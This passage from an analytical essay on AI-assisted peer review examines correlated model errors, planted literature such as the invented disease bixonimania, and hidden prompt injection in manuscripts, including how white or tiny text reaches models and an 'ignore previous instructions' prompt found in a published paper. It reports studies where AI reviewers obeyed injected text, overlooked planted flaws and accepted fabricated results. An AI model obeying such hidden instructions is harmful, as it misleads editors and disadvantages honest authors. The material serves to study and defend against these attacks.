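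Copies of one model are worse still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between their forecasting errors. At that correlation, the formula gives ten copies the value of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

These figures for peer review are rough, because Baumann and colleagues measured the correlation between reviewers' scores, not between their errors. Two reviewers who both recognise a good paper will also agree, so the correlations between errors are probably lower than 0.18 and 0.49. The models might also agree more than people do because the models judge better. Human scores are so noisy that even a perfect judge's scores should correlate with them at only about 0.4, but the models' scores reached only 0.15, which is some evidence against this explanation.

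Different LLMs catch different errors, so pooling reviews from several of them may produce a better list of problems, even if it does little to improve the average score.

A deceptive author is more likely to succeed when reviewers make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw, all three miss it about a third of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 70% of the time when their mistakes are identical. Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick that works on one human reviewer doesn't transfer to the others. At a conference with thousands of reviewers, an author can't know which of them will get the paper. A trick that fools a conference's official AI reviewer could work on every submission.

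### Papers written by models

A model may also prefer papers written by other models. Li and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek's models write a paper on the same topic as each one. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the models predicted the results instead. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues didn't let a generated paper report a larger improvement than its human-written counterpart.

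Three models then reviewed both sets and scored the generated papers higher by an average of 0.14 to 0.33 points. GPT-5.5 would have accepted 56% of the generated papers and 47% of the human ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have accepted 71% and 47%. Both models would therefore have accepted more than half of a set of papers whose experiments never took place.

The evidence that human reviewers would have chosen differently is weaker. Li and colleagues showed people the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly favoured the generated paper, without saying which papers were generated. In 30 judgments, people preferred the human paper 17 times and the generated one 10 times, with three ties. That difference could easily be chance, and pairs chosen for an extreme gap don't show how people would judge typical pairs. The models may have been responding to the style of the generated papers,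 which were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, or to something else.

Shared mistakes could add to this advantage. In a separate test by Kim, Garg and colleagues, one model marked other models' answers. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer may likewise miss a false statement in a generated paper because it would have written the same thing.

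### Literature that someone has planted

A model judges a paper partly by what it learned in training and what it finds when it searches the web. An author can add to both by publishing false material elsewhere.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easy this is by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by the blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team posted two blog entries and two preprints about it online. They made the deception obvious, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section said the whole paper was made up.

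Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease. *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, a Smithsonian magazine article that draws on a report in *Nature*, says Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which implied it was real. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots ruled out more common conditions before suggesting bixonimania. The answers came so soon after the first posts that the chatbots more likely found the material by searching the web than learned it in training.

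People made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024 *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted it in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says the authors disagree with the decision. The following month, the preprint server withdrew one of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), almost two years after posting it.

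Reference checkers would not have caught this citation, because the preprint existed. Anyone who opened it would have seen that it was a joke, so probably neither the authors nor the journal's reviewers had read it. An AI reviewer that searched for the name before the retraction could have found several apparently independent sources. One of them was the *Cureus* paper, which made the invention more credible than the blog posts could because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

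Nobody asked a model to review a paper about bixonimania, so the case doesn't show how much planted literature can change a verdict. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving AI reviewers slanted summaries of related work, which described a paper's field as either flourishing or stagnant. The effects were small. Positive summaries raised Gemini's scores by 0.16 points and negative ones lowered GPT-5.1's by 0.31, but the other two changes could have been chance. Wang and colleagues know of no confirmed attack on the scientific papers that models learn from.

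### The price of a plausible fake

Bohannon needed help from Harvard biologists to write a fake paper with the right kind of flaws, whereas Skuse made a professional-looking manuscript with free chatbots. Paper mills were already producing plausible fakes in large numbers, but almost anyone can now make one.

AI companies train their models to refuse some of these requests. Alexander Alemi, a researcher at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, tested 13 models with requests that ranged from naive curiosity to outright fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. But in longer exchanges, every model helped with at least some of the requests, even after replies as bland as "can you tell me more". Sometimes that help was information the user could act on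 rather than a finished paper.

Anthropic's Claude models resisted best, and xAI's Grok models and early GPT versions did worst. Alemi works for Anthropic, whose coding assistant designed and ran most of the test, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.6 used a stricter measure, how often a model produced content that someone could use for fraud. The rate was about 1% for Opus 4.6 and over 30% for Grok-3.

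Refusals can slow down a careless cheat but can't reliably stop a persistent one, who can rephrase the request or switch to a more compliant model. Turner needed only a few attempts to get his absurd paper out of Opus 4.6. Many of the steps are also innocent on their own, and a request to tidy up a methods section looks the same whether or not the experiment took place.

### What a model removes

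A model also resists some attacks that work on people. It doesn't get tired, so a paper at the end of a long queue gets as much attention as the first. Nobody can bribe it, and it has no former students or rivals among the authors. Some authors have recommended friends as reviewers, or invented reviewers whose email addresses they controlled, but such recommendations can't influence an official AI reviewer's part of the verdict. The model also can't join a collusion ring, a group of researchers who agree to review one another's papers favourably.

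These benefits depend on the venue choosing and running the model. When a reviewer consults an LLM privately, the author can still choose or bribe the reviewer, who can now have the model write a favourable report within minutes. In either case, the editor remains open to influence and can overrule a model's report.

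## Hidden prompts in manuscripts

An author can try to influence an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in a manuscript. Since 2025, readers have found such prompts in preprints and journal papers. Most of them asked for a favourable review.

Security researchers call the wider class of attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't communicate with the model directly but places instructions in a web page or file. The model then follows them, although its user only wanted it to read the text. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, traces the rise of these attacks to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon began hiding white text in their résumés to influence screening software.

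### Why a model sees more than a reader

A PDF normally stores a page of text as characters with their position, font, size and colour, and a viewing program draws the page from that information. If an author sets a sentence in white on a white background, readers see a blank space, but the sentence is still in the file. Software that prepares a paper for an LLM often copies the characters straight from the file without drawing the page. The colour and size are lost, so the model receives the white sentence in the same form as the abstract.

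Other software converts the page to an image and then recognises the letters in it, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). White letters on a white page don't show up in the image, so they never reach the model.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested five ways of reading a PDF. He added a sentence to a conference template in ordinary black type, in white, and in letters too small to notice. ChatGPT's website, the text-extraction program PyMuPDF and Mistral's OCR service extracted all three versions from the PDF. Google's Gemini website extracted only the black one, as did Mistral's service when given an image of the page. A reviewer who uploaded the same manuscript to two chatbots could therefore get one review influenced by a hidden prompt and one that wasn't.

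The software can also remove a hidden prompt when it shortens the paper. *Beyond Imitation* mentions an AI reviewer that usually cuts a paper's conclusion, and any hidden text in it, to save space.

A hidden prompt works only if the model obeys it. A human reviewer who found an order to praise the paper would recognise it as part of the manuscript and probably as an attempt to cheat. But an LLM receives the reviewer's request and the manuscript as one sequence of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions. Collu, Salviati and colleagues explain in *Publish to Perish* (2025) that LLMs can't reliably distinguish between instructions from the company that runs them, the user's questions and outside material. Developers have trained models to give some instructions priority over others, but Collu and colleagues note that attackers have quickly found wording that defeats each new defence.

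In Keuper's tests, the models that ignored his prompts most completely also tended to ignore the reviewer's instructions, for example by giving scores that did not exist on the conference's scale. He speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate.

### Eighteen preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints on arXiv. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. Ten days later, *Nature* counted 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which probably explains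 most of the difference.

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also found 18 by searching arXiv for typical phrases. He sorted the prompts into four types:

| Type | Papers | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Only praise, in some cases with no negative points |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper for its contributions, rigour and novelty |
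| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Four listed strengths, and only trivial weaknesses that the authors could easily fix |

Seven of the ten prompts for a positive review were identical, and the three detailed outlines shared the same text. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied the prompts from one another. The practice may have begun with Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested on social media in November 2024 that authors facing harsh reviews from reviewers who used LLMs could hide "some extra guidance for the LLM" in their papers.

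Lin describes his count as a lower bound. His searches could only find wording he thought to look for, authors can remove a prompt once the reviews are in, and conference submissions are often not public. CNA's *NUS researchers tried to influence AI-generated peer reviews* found a hidden prompt in the last annex of a National University of Singapore paper. The prompt was in the version dated 22 May 2025 but not in the one dated 24 June, and it could still be found only because the May version stayed online.

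Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers and on Google Scholar, and found no hidden prompts on the other servers or in peer-reviewed papers. He thought the tactic might not yet have spread beyond arXiv, or might depend on the skills and habits of computer scientists.

When reporters asked about the prompts, an associate professor at KAIST who had co-written one of the papers called the prompt inappropriate and said the team would withdraw the paper from that year's ICML. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines on AI. The National University of Singapore called its researchers' prompt "an apparent attempt to influence AI-generated peer reviews". A professor at Waseda defended the practice as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

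### A prompt in a published paper

By late 2026, hidden prompts had turned up outside arXiv. In October, the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the paper contained a prompt telling an LLM to ignore its previous instructions, write a positive review immediately and avoid mentioning negative points. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn.

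The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated the paper and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), a news summary from Tomorrow's Publisher, reports that the authors confirmed inserting the prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, as white one-point text in the data availability statement. The summary attributes these details to Retraction Watch.

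The confirmation rules out an innocent explanation, such as a template that already contained the text. The authors added the prompt to a revised version, so they had probably already seen a first round of reviews and may have suspected that an LLM wrote one of them. But they may equally have added it just in case.

Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers, authors trying to game a ruthless system, and publishers who leave steps such as the final copy-edit to machines. The prompt survived until publication, so she was right that something failed in production. But the reviewers may have read the paper, since even an attentive person would not have seen a prompt in white one-point type.

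Around the same time, Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in published research, found a prompt inside a figure in a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin's searches had found nothing. Retraction Watch reports that the text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a "balanced but ultimately good review". Such a review would look less suspicious to an editor than unmixed praise. Brown found the prompt by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The journal version no longer contained it.

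### The "lazy reviewer" defence

The Waseda professor argued that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and that a prompt only AI can read is a check on those who break the rule. More than a fifth of the reviewers surveyed under ICML's 2026 ban did admit using an LLM. Authors also have reason to be angry. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal who thought the hidden prompts were "brilliant", had received a review that still contained a chatbot's remark about the review's improved clarity and structure. An author who loses a publication because of such a review can rarely prove that the reviewer used AI.

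Whether hidden prompts really serve as a check depends on what they ask for. Collu and colleagues describe three reasons why an author might hide one:

- to stop the model from producing a useful review, so that the reviewer has to do the work
- to leave a recognisable mark in the review, so that the author can prove that an LLM wrote it
- to get a favourable review.

A hidden prompt that tells the model to refuse or to leave a mark would hinder a lazy reviewer without improving the paper's chances. Lin suggests that a prompt meant only to catch reviewers who use an LLM could tell the model to review a completely different paper. But all 18 prompts in his collection asked for praise or acceptance, and none asked the model to refuse or to leave a mark.

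A hidden request for praise doesn't catch lazy reviewers, because the resulting report looks like any other glowing report and gives the author neither evidence of misconduct nor a reason to complain. It also can't deter reviewers who don't know it is there. The defence makes no sense at a venue where the organisers run an AI reviewer themselves, because no lazy reviewer is involved.

A better defence is that authors are protecting themselves against a machine's unfair criticism. But authors who wanted only that could ask for a fair review, or ask the reviewer to read the paper in person. The detailed outlines in Lin's collection instead contained instructions to praise particular strengths and present any weaknesses as minor. These instructions would also have given their authors an advantage over honest competitors for a limited number of places.

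ICML rejected the defence in July 2025, stating that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct even though reviewers aren't allowed to use LLMs (quoted in Willison, 2025). It compared this to bribery, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take the bribe. It allowed hidden prompts meant to detect LLM use, and some conference organisers now insert these themselves. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a NeurIPS reviewer who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the organisers' prompt.

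Lin is more cautious about blame and calls self-serving hidden prompts a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, because a researcher who copied a sentence from social media may not have thought much about it. This is fair to some researchers who used the one-line prompts, but it is harder to believe that anyone copied the detailed outline naively. Institutions have since moved towards ICML's view. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* notes that ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new South Korean guidelines that ban them.

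### Do hidden prompts work?

Researchers have tested hidden prompts by adding them to papers and comparing the reviews. The results range from no effect to complete control of the verdict, depending on the model, the hidden prompt's wording, and what the reviewer asked the model to do.

#### The ceiling effect

In the main part of his study, Keuper had ten models review each of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 with no added prompt, with a flattering prompt and with a hostile prompt. The flattering prompt called the paper really good and asked for high scores, and the hostile prompt did the opposite. He told all the models that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of its papers. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of papers rated borderline accept or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

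| Model | No prompt | Flattering prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The flattering prompt raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 percentage points but Mistral Medium's by only one. Mistral Medium already accepted 99% of the papers without a hidden prompt, so its rate could rise by at most one point. It was not more resistant to hidden prompts, since the hostile one made it reject every paper.

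DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 look resistant to hidden prompts for a different reason. More than half of their ratings were numbers that aren't on ICLR's scale, so they were failing at the basic task and a reviewer would be unlikely to choose them.

The ceiling effect makes hidden prompts look weaker than they are, but it also limits what a cheat can gain, because editors soon learn to ignore a model that recommends accepting everything. As developers and venues make AI reviewers stricter, the reviewers' verdicts become more useful, and a cheat can gain more by inflating them. Acceptance rates can also hide an effect on scores. A paper that moves from borderline accept to strong accept counts as accepted both times, but the higher score could move it ahead of other papers in a conference's ranking.

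*Beyond Imitation* ran into the same problem in 2026. Its authors added tiny white text to the conclusions of papers that ICLR had rejected. They expected the unaltered papers to score low, but AI reviewers already rated them above borderline acceptance. The authors suggest that the arXiv versions were better than the rejected ones because the researchers had revised them after peer review. The models' leniency may be another reason.

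#### Prompts from real papers

Keuper passed his prompts to the models directly before the text of the paper. Real authors put theirs in an abstract, an annex or a data statement, where they may not work as well. Collu and colleagues took a prompt from one of the arXiv preprints, which asked for only positive comments, added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected, and had GPT-4o write five reviews of each version. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other stayed at 8. Ratings that high left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the model still listed weaknesses even though the prompt included an instruction not to.

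They then wrote stronger prompts and tried them on 26 rejected ICLR 2024 papers. The prompts generally succeeded with GPT-4o and with o3, which replaced it in the test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on whether the prompt suited the model. Prompts that other authors had used in real papers worked less well or not at all. So the authors whom Nikkei exposed may have risked their reputations for no benefit, though a more skilled author could have got the review they wanted.

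Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT-5-mini and 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. General requests for a positive review raised ratings only slightly and left the lists of strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. Instructions aimed at specific parts of the review, such as the rating or the weaknesses, changed those parts substantially.

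Keuper got GPT-5-mini to accept every paper with a general request, but the same model mostly resisted hidden prompts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They had set it up to review much more strictly, telling it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths and to compare each paper with an example for each possible score. The placement of the prompts also differed, so the strict set-up may not fully explain the difference. Lin's small test suggests that strict instructions help, since hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

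*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* reports 5,600 trials on papers that NeurIPS and ICLR published before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones. These rates don't measure how often the instructions turned a rejection into an acceptance. The high rate for Gemini is surprising because its website ignored white and tiny text in Keuper's test. Google may have changed how the service reads PDFs, or the two studies may have hidden their text differently.

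#### Flaws that the model stops reporting

An editor may disregard a model's recommendation and still rely on its list of errors, the part of the job LLMs seem to do best. A hidden prompt can damage that list too. For *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues prepared four versions of one urology paper. One had no deliberate flaws, and the others had flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. The researchers added a sentence in white text that called the article excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini then reviewed every version 30 times under each set of conditions.

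On a five-point scale, the hidden sentence raised the average score from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude. The models went from recommending acceptance for none of the papers to recommending it for nearly all of them. There was no ceiling effect on acceptances because the models could at first recommend revision instead, as reviewers do with most papers they like.

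The hidden sentence also reduced the share of reviews that found every planted flaw, from 18.9% to 8.5%. For flaws in the methods section, the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. The sentence only described the article as excellent and didn't instruct the models to conceal anything. The missed flaws are more worrying than the higher scores, because a reviewer careful enough to ignore the model's verdict may still assume that the model has checked the methods.

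Choi and colleagues also gave the models a strict instruction to be critical. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions every time, with higher scores than it had given without the hidden sentence. This conflicts with the results of Zhu and Lin, perhaps because the three models were small and already old. The test also used only one paper, so the 30 repetitions show how consistently these models behave but not how they would treat other manuscripts.

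### Does it help to warn the model?

Choi's strict instruction never mentioned hidden text. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested an explicit warning. They used 180 papers on critical care and cardiology, half of them preprints and half from leading journals, and removed anything that showed where the papers came from. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 reviewed each paper three times in July and August 2025:

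1. The model reviewed the original paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it.
2. The researchers added a hidden prompt, in white, that asked for the opposite recommendation, and the model reviewed the paper again.
3. The model reviewed the same altered paper, but this time the reviewer's request told it to disregard any recommendation within the manuscript and to report any that it found.

Across 720 comparisons (four models on each of 180 papers), the hidden prompts reversed 608 recommendations (84.4%), and still reversed 553 (76.8%) after the warning. Tomazini and colleagues concluded that warning the models "does not meaningfully reduce their susceptibility to manipulation".

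#### Most of the prompts asked for rejection

That conclusion depends on counting prompts to reject a paper together with prompts to accept one. The models had accepted between 82% and 98% of the original papers, so the opposite recommendation was usually a rejection. Of the 720 hidden prompts, 643 were prompts to reject and only 77 were prompts to accept, the kind that authors who want to cheat would use.

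The counts in the table add up the results that Tomazini and colleagues give for each model. Each cell shows how many recommendations changed.

| Model | Asked to accept | Asked to accept, with warning | Asked to reject | Asked to reject, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 124 of 153 | 133 of 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 161 of 165 | 145 of 165 |
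| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 88 of 148 | 67 of 148 |
| All four | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |

The warning barely reduced the success rate of prompts that asked for rejection, from 86% to 81%, but it nearly halved the success rate of prompts that asked for acceptance, from 58% to 31%. Cheating authors want acceptance, so the warning did help against them, contrary to the study's summary.

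The warning didn't help every model in the same way. Even with it, GPT-4 never reported a hidden prompt. It accepted fewer papers and rejected more, so the new wording may have just made it harsher towards every paper. Gemini and Claude followed the hidden prompts less often, whether the prompts asked for acceptance or rejection, as we'd expect if the warning worked. Without GPT-4, successes for prompts asking for acceptance still fell from 33 out of 50 to 14.

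#### Noticing a prompt and resisting it

Models often detected the hidden prompt and changed their recommendation anyway, which Tomazini and colleagues describe as a gap between awareness and resistance. After the warning, DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1% of the papers but changed its recommendation for all but one. Claude reported it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation in 38.9%.

Claude may have been reacting to the presence of a hidden prompt rather than obeying it. After the warning, 67 of its 70 changes were from acceptance to rejection. A reviewer who discovers a secret instruction in a manuscript has a good reason to distrust the authors and recommend rejection, whatever the instruction says. Before the warning, Claude had refused to review 19 of the papers, citing "ethical violations", so it treated the hidden text as misconduct at least some of the time. The study couldn't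 separate obedience from disapproval, because for most papers both lead to a rejection. When the prompt asked for acceptance, where the two lead to different results, the warned Claude obeyed only 3 times out of 32.

#### How far to trust the 77

The smaller sample is more relevant, but it has weaknesses. Gemini and DeepSeek together contributed only 18 papers, and some papers probably appear more than once because several models rejected them. Tomazini and colleagues also didn't have the models review the unaltered papers a second time. Verdicts vary from one review to the next, so some of the 58 changes, and some of the 31 that remained after the warning, might have happened without the prompts. The true success rate of the flattering prompts is therefore probably lower than 75%.

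A 40% success rate would still attract cheats, so a warning is not enough on its own. Venues can also remove hidden text before a model sees it. But a warning takes only one sentence, and a venue that runs its own AI reviewer can add it to the prompt for every review, while a reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot has to think of adding it.

#### Old models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and some were small, cheap versions even then. Tomazini and colleagues chose free or inexpensive models because individual reviewers were most likely to use them, and left out advanced reasoning models. Models of the same period could still differ considerably, as hidden prompts influenced Claude Opus 4 much less often than the other three. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* showed in 2026 that the weakness has outlasted most of these models, but the older percentages aren't reliable estimates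 for a current AI reviewer.

### Whether a prompt has changed a real decision

No one has shown that a hidden prompt changed the outcome for a real submission. For a prompt to have that effect, someone must give the manuscript to an LLM using software that picks up the hidden text, and the model must follow it. The reviewer must then pass on the model's assessment without correcting it, and the editor must give that review enough weight to reach a different decision.

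The first step, a reviewer using an LLM, is quite likely. If each of three reviewers independently has a 22.5% chance of using one, the share that admitted it under ICML's ban, there is a 53% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.775³). The chance that two or more do is only about 13%, so a hidden prompt would usually have to succeed by influencing just one of the three reviews. These figures are rough, because some reviewers who admitted using an LLM may have used it only to polish their own text, while others probably used one and did not admit it.

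An official AI reviewer reads every paper, so there is no uncertainty about whether an LLM will read the manuscript, but its review may have little influence on the decision. Lin notes that the AI reviews at AAAI-26 came without scores, so a hidden prompt there could at most have added praise or removed criticism.

The known cases don't show whether hidden prompts work. ICML had accepted the KAIST paper before its authors withdrew it, but the paper might have been good enough without the prompt, and nobody has shown that any of its reviewers used an LLM. The same is true of the retracted Taylor & Francis paper. *Nature*'s reporters also found it unclear how much effect the prompts had. Even the number of attempts is unknown, because most searches have covered public preprints and published papers, and authors have had time to remove the prompts from those.

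Conference organisers could find out much more because they have the original files, reviews and decisions. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML* asked those two conferences to search their submissions for hidden instructions to LLMs and find out how common they were and when they began. Organisers could then compare the reviews of those papers with reviews of similar papers without prompts, and check the unusually favourable reviews for signs of LLM use.

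## Raising a model's score without hidden text

A venue can remove hidden text from a manuscript before a model reads it, but an author can still raise the paper's score without hidden text. The author can invent results, which is fraud, or use presentation gaming, which means rewording or repackaging the paper without changing its scientific content. Both have worked on AI reviewers in experiments, although the most quoted figures overstate how reliable presentation gaming is.

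### Papers with invented results

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated research. GPT-5 proposed topics in AI research and wrote complete papers on them without running any experiments. It made up the results, produced figures and tables from them, and wrote the text and references to match. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and could not revise a paper after seeing a review, so a determined cheat could have done better.

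Each paper used one of five kinds of manipulation, or all five together. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores.

| Manipulation | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | Questioned by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge improvements over the best existing method | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
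| Elaborate statistics, such as very precise p-values | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Flawless presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The researchers set the thresholds by running the same three models on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the stricter threshold, an average score of 7, the models' acceptance rate for real papers came closest to ICLR's own 31.7%. Above the looser one, 6.67, a real paper had at least an even chance of having been accepted by ICLR. Because three reviewers gave whole-number scores, the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer. That difference changed the fake papers' acceptance rates by 15 to 18 percentage points, which means many of the fakes scored near the thresholds.

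The comparison with real papers matters more than the headline figure of 82%. At the stricter threshold, even the least successful fakes did about as well as real submissions, and the fakes claiming huge improvements did twice as well. We would expect this from reviewers who trust reported data, because a large improvement, if real, is a good reason to accept a paper.

### Raising a concern and accepting anyway

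The models' reviews sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify these reviews. Depending on the manipulation, o3 raised such concerns for 26% to 51% of the papers. The other two models did so for fewer than 9%.

But the models often scored a paper high enough for acceptance even after raising a concern about it. o3 did so for between 26% and 52% of the papers it had questioned. o4-mini did so for 50% to 100%, but it raised so few concerns that these figures come from only a handful of papers. Some editors in Bohannon's test also accepted a paper after a reviewer had named its flaws, but they stood to gain a fee.

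A reviewing model fills in a form with comments and a score, but nothing on the form makes the score depend on the comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a similar problem with reworded papers, where the reviewer may still recognise a weakness but give it less weight in the overall judgement. An editor who sorts papers by score would therefore miss a warning that appears in the full review.

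As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues tried asking the models for an integrity check. They used 100 papers, half of them real ICLR submissions and half fabricated. The models wrote an ordinary review of each paper and also labeled it as supported by its evidence or at risk of being fabricated, quoting lines to justify the label. With the check, at least one model raised a concern about 86% of the papers, up from 57%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold and from 37% to 58% at the looser one.

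Their explanation is that the models' integrity concerns only weakly influence their scores. This explains why acceptances didn't fall, but not why they rose. One possibility is that a model no longer counts its concerns in the score once it has recorded them under a separate heading. Another is that a model scores a paper more generously after declaring its evidence sound. Neither o4-mini nor GPT-4.1 labelled any fabricated paper as a risk. Nobody has tested either idea. The acceptance rates also combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers.

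### Telling invented results from real ones

In a second version of the test, the models wrote no review and only had to say whether the paper was fabricated. The table shows how often each model flagged the fakes and how often it wrongly flagged real submissions.

| Model | Review plus check: fakes flagged | Review plus check: real papers flagged | Check only: fakes flagged | Check only: real papers flagged |
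|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82% | 45% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 12% |

Tossing a coin would classify half of these papers correctly. o3 with a full review did best, classifying 67% correctly, and the other results were between 45% and 57%. In both versions, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fake ones.

Even at its best result, o3 would flag too many genuine papers to be useful for screening. At a journal with 10,000 submissions, 200 of them fake, it would flag about 163 of the fakes and 4,400 of the 9,800 genuine papers.

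The models saw only the manuscript, and GPT-5 had written each paper around numbers it invented, so there was often nothing for the models to find. But some manipulations, such as a gap in a proof or a missing comparison, are visible in the text, and the models questioned papers with these flaws no more often than the rest.

The experiment was limited to papers about AI and to reviewing models from 2025 that couldn't search the literature or run code. No human reviewers read the papers, so nobody knows whether people would have rejected more of them.

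Newer models may be better at recognising fabricated papers, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised Turner's absurd protein paper as nonsense, but GPT-5.5 would have accepted more than half of the papers with predicted results in the LLM-REVal experiment. I therefore expect exact rates to change with each generation of models, but consistent invented data to remain difficult to recognise.

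### Rewording a real paper

An author who games the presentation has done the research and changes only how the paper describes it. Baumann and colleagues call the automated version "paper laundering". They reported an average gain of 0.45 points after a single rewrite, across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models.

Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging words ("may", "suggests") and more emphatic words ("strong", "robust"). But some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and one of the four prompts instructed the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer directly. The 0.45-point increase therefore did not come from style alone.

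#### Changing only the abstract

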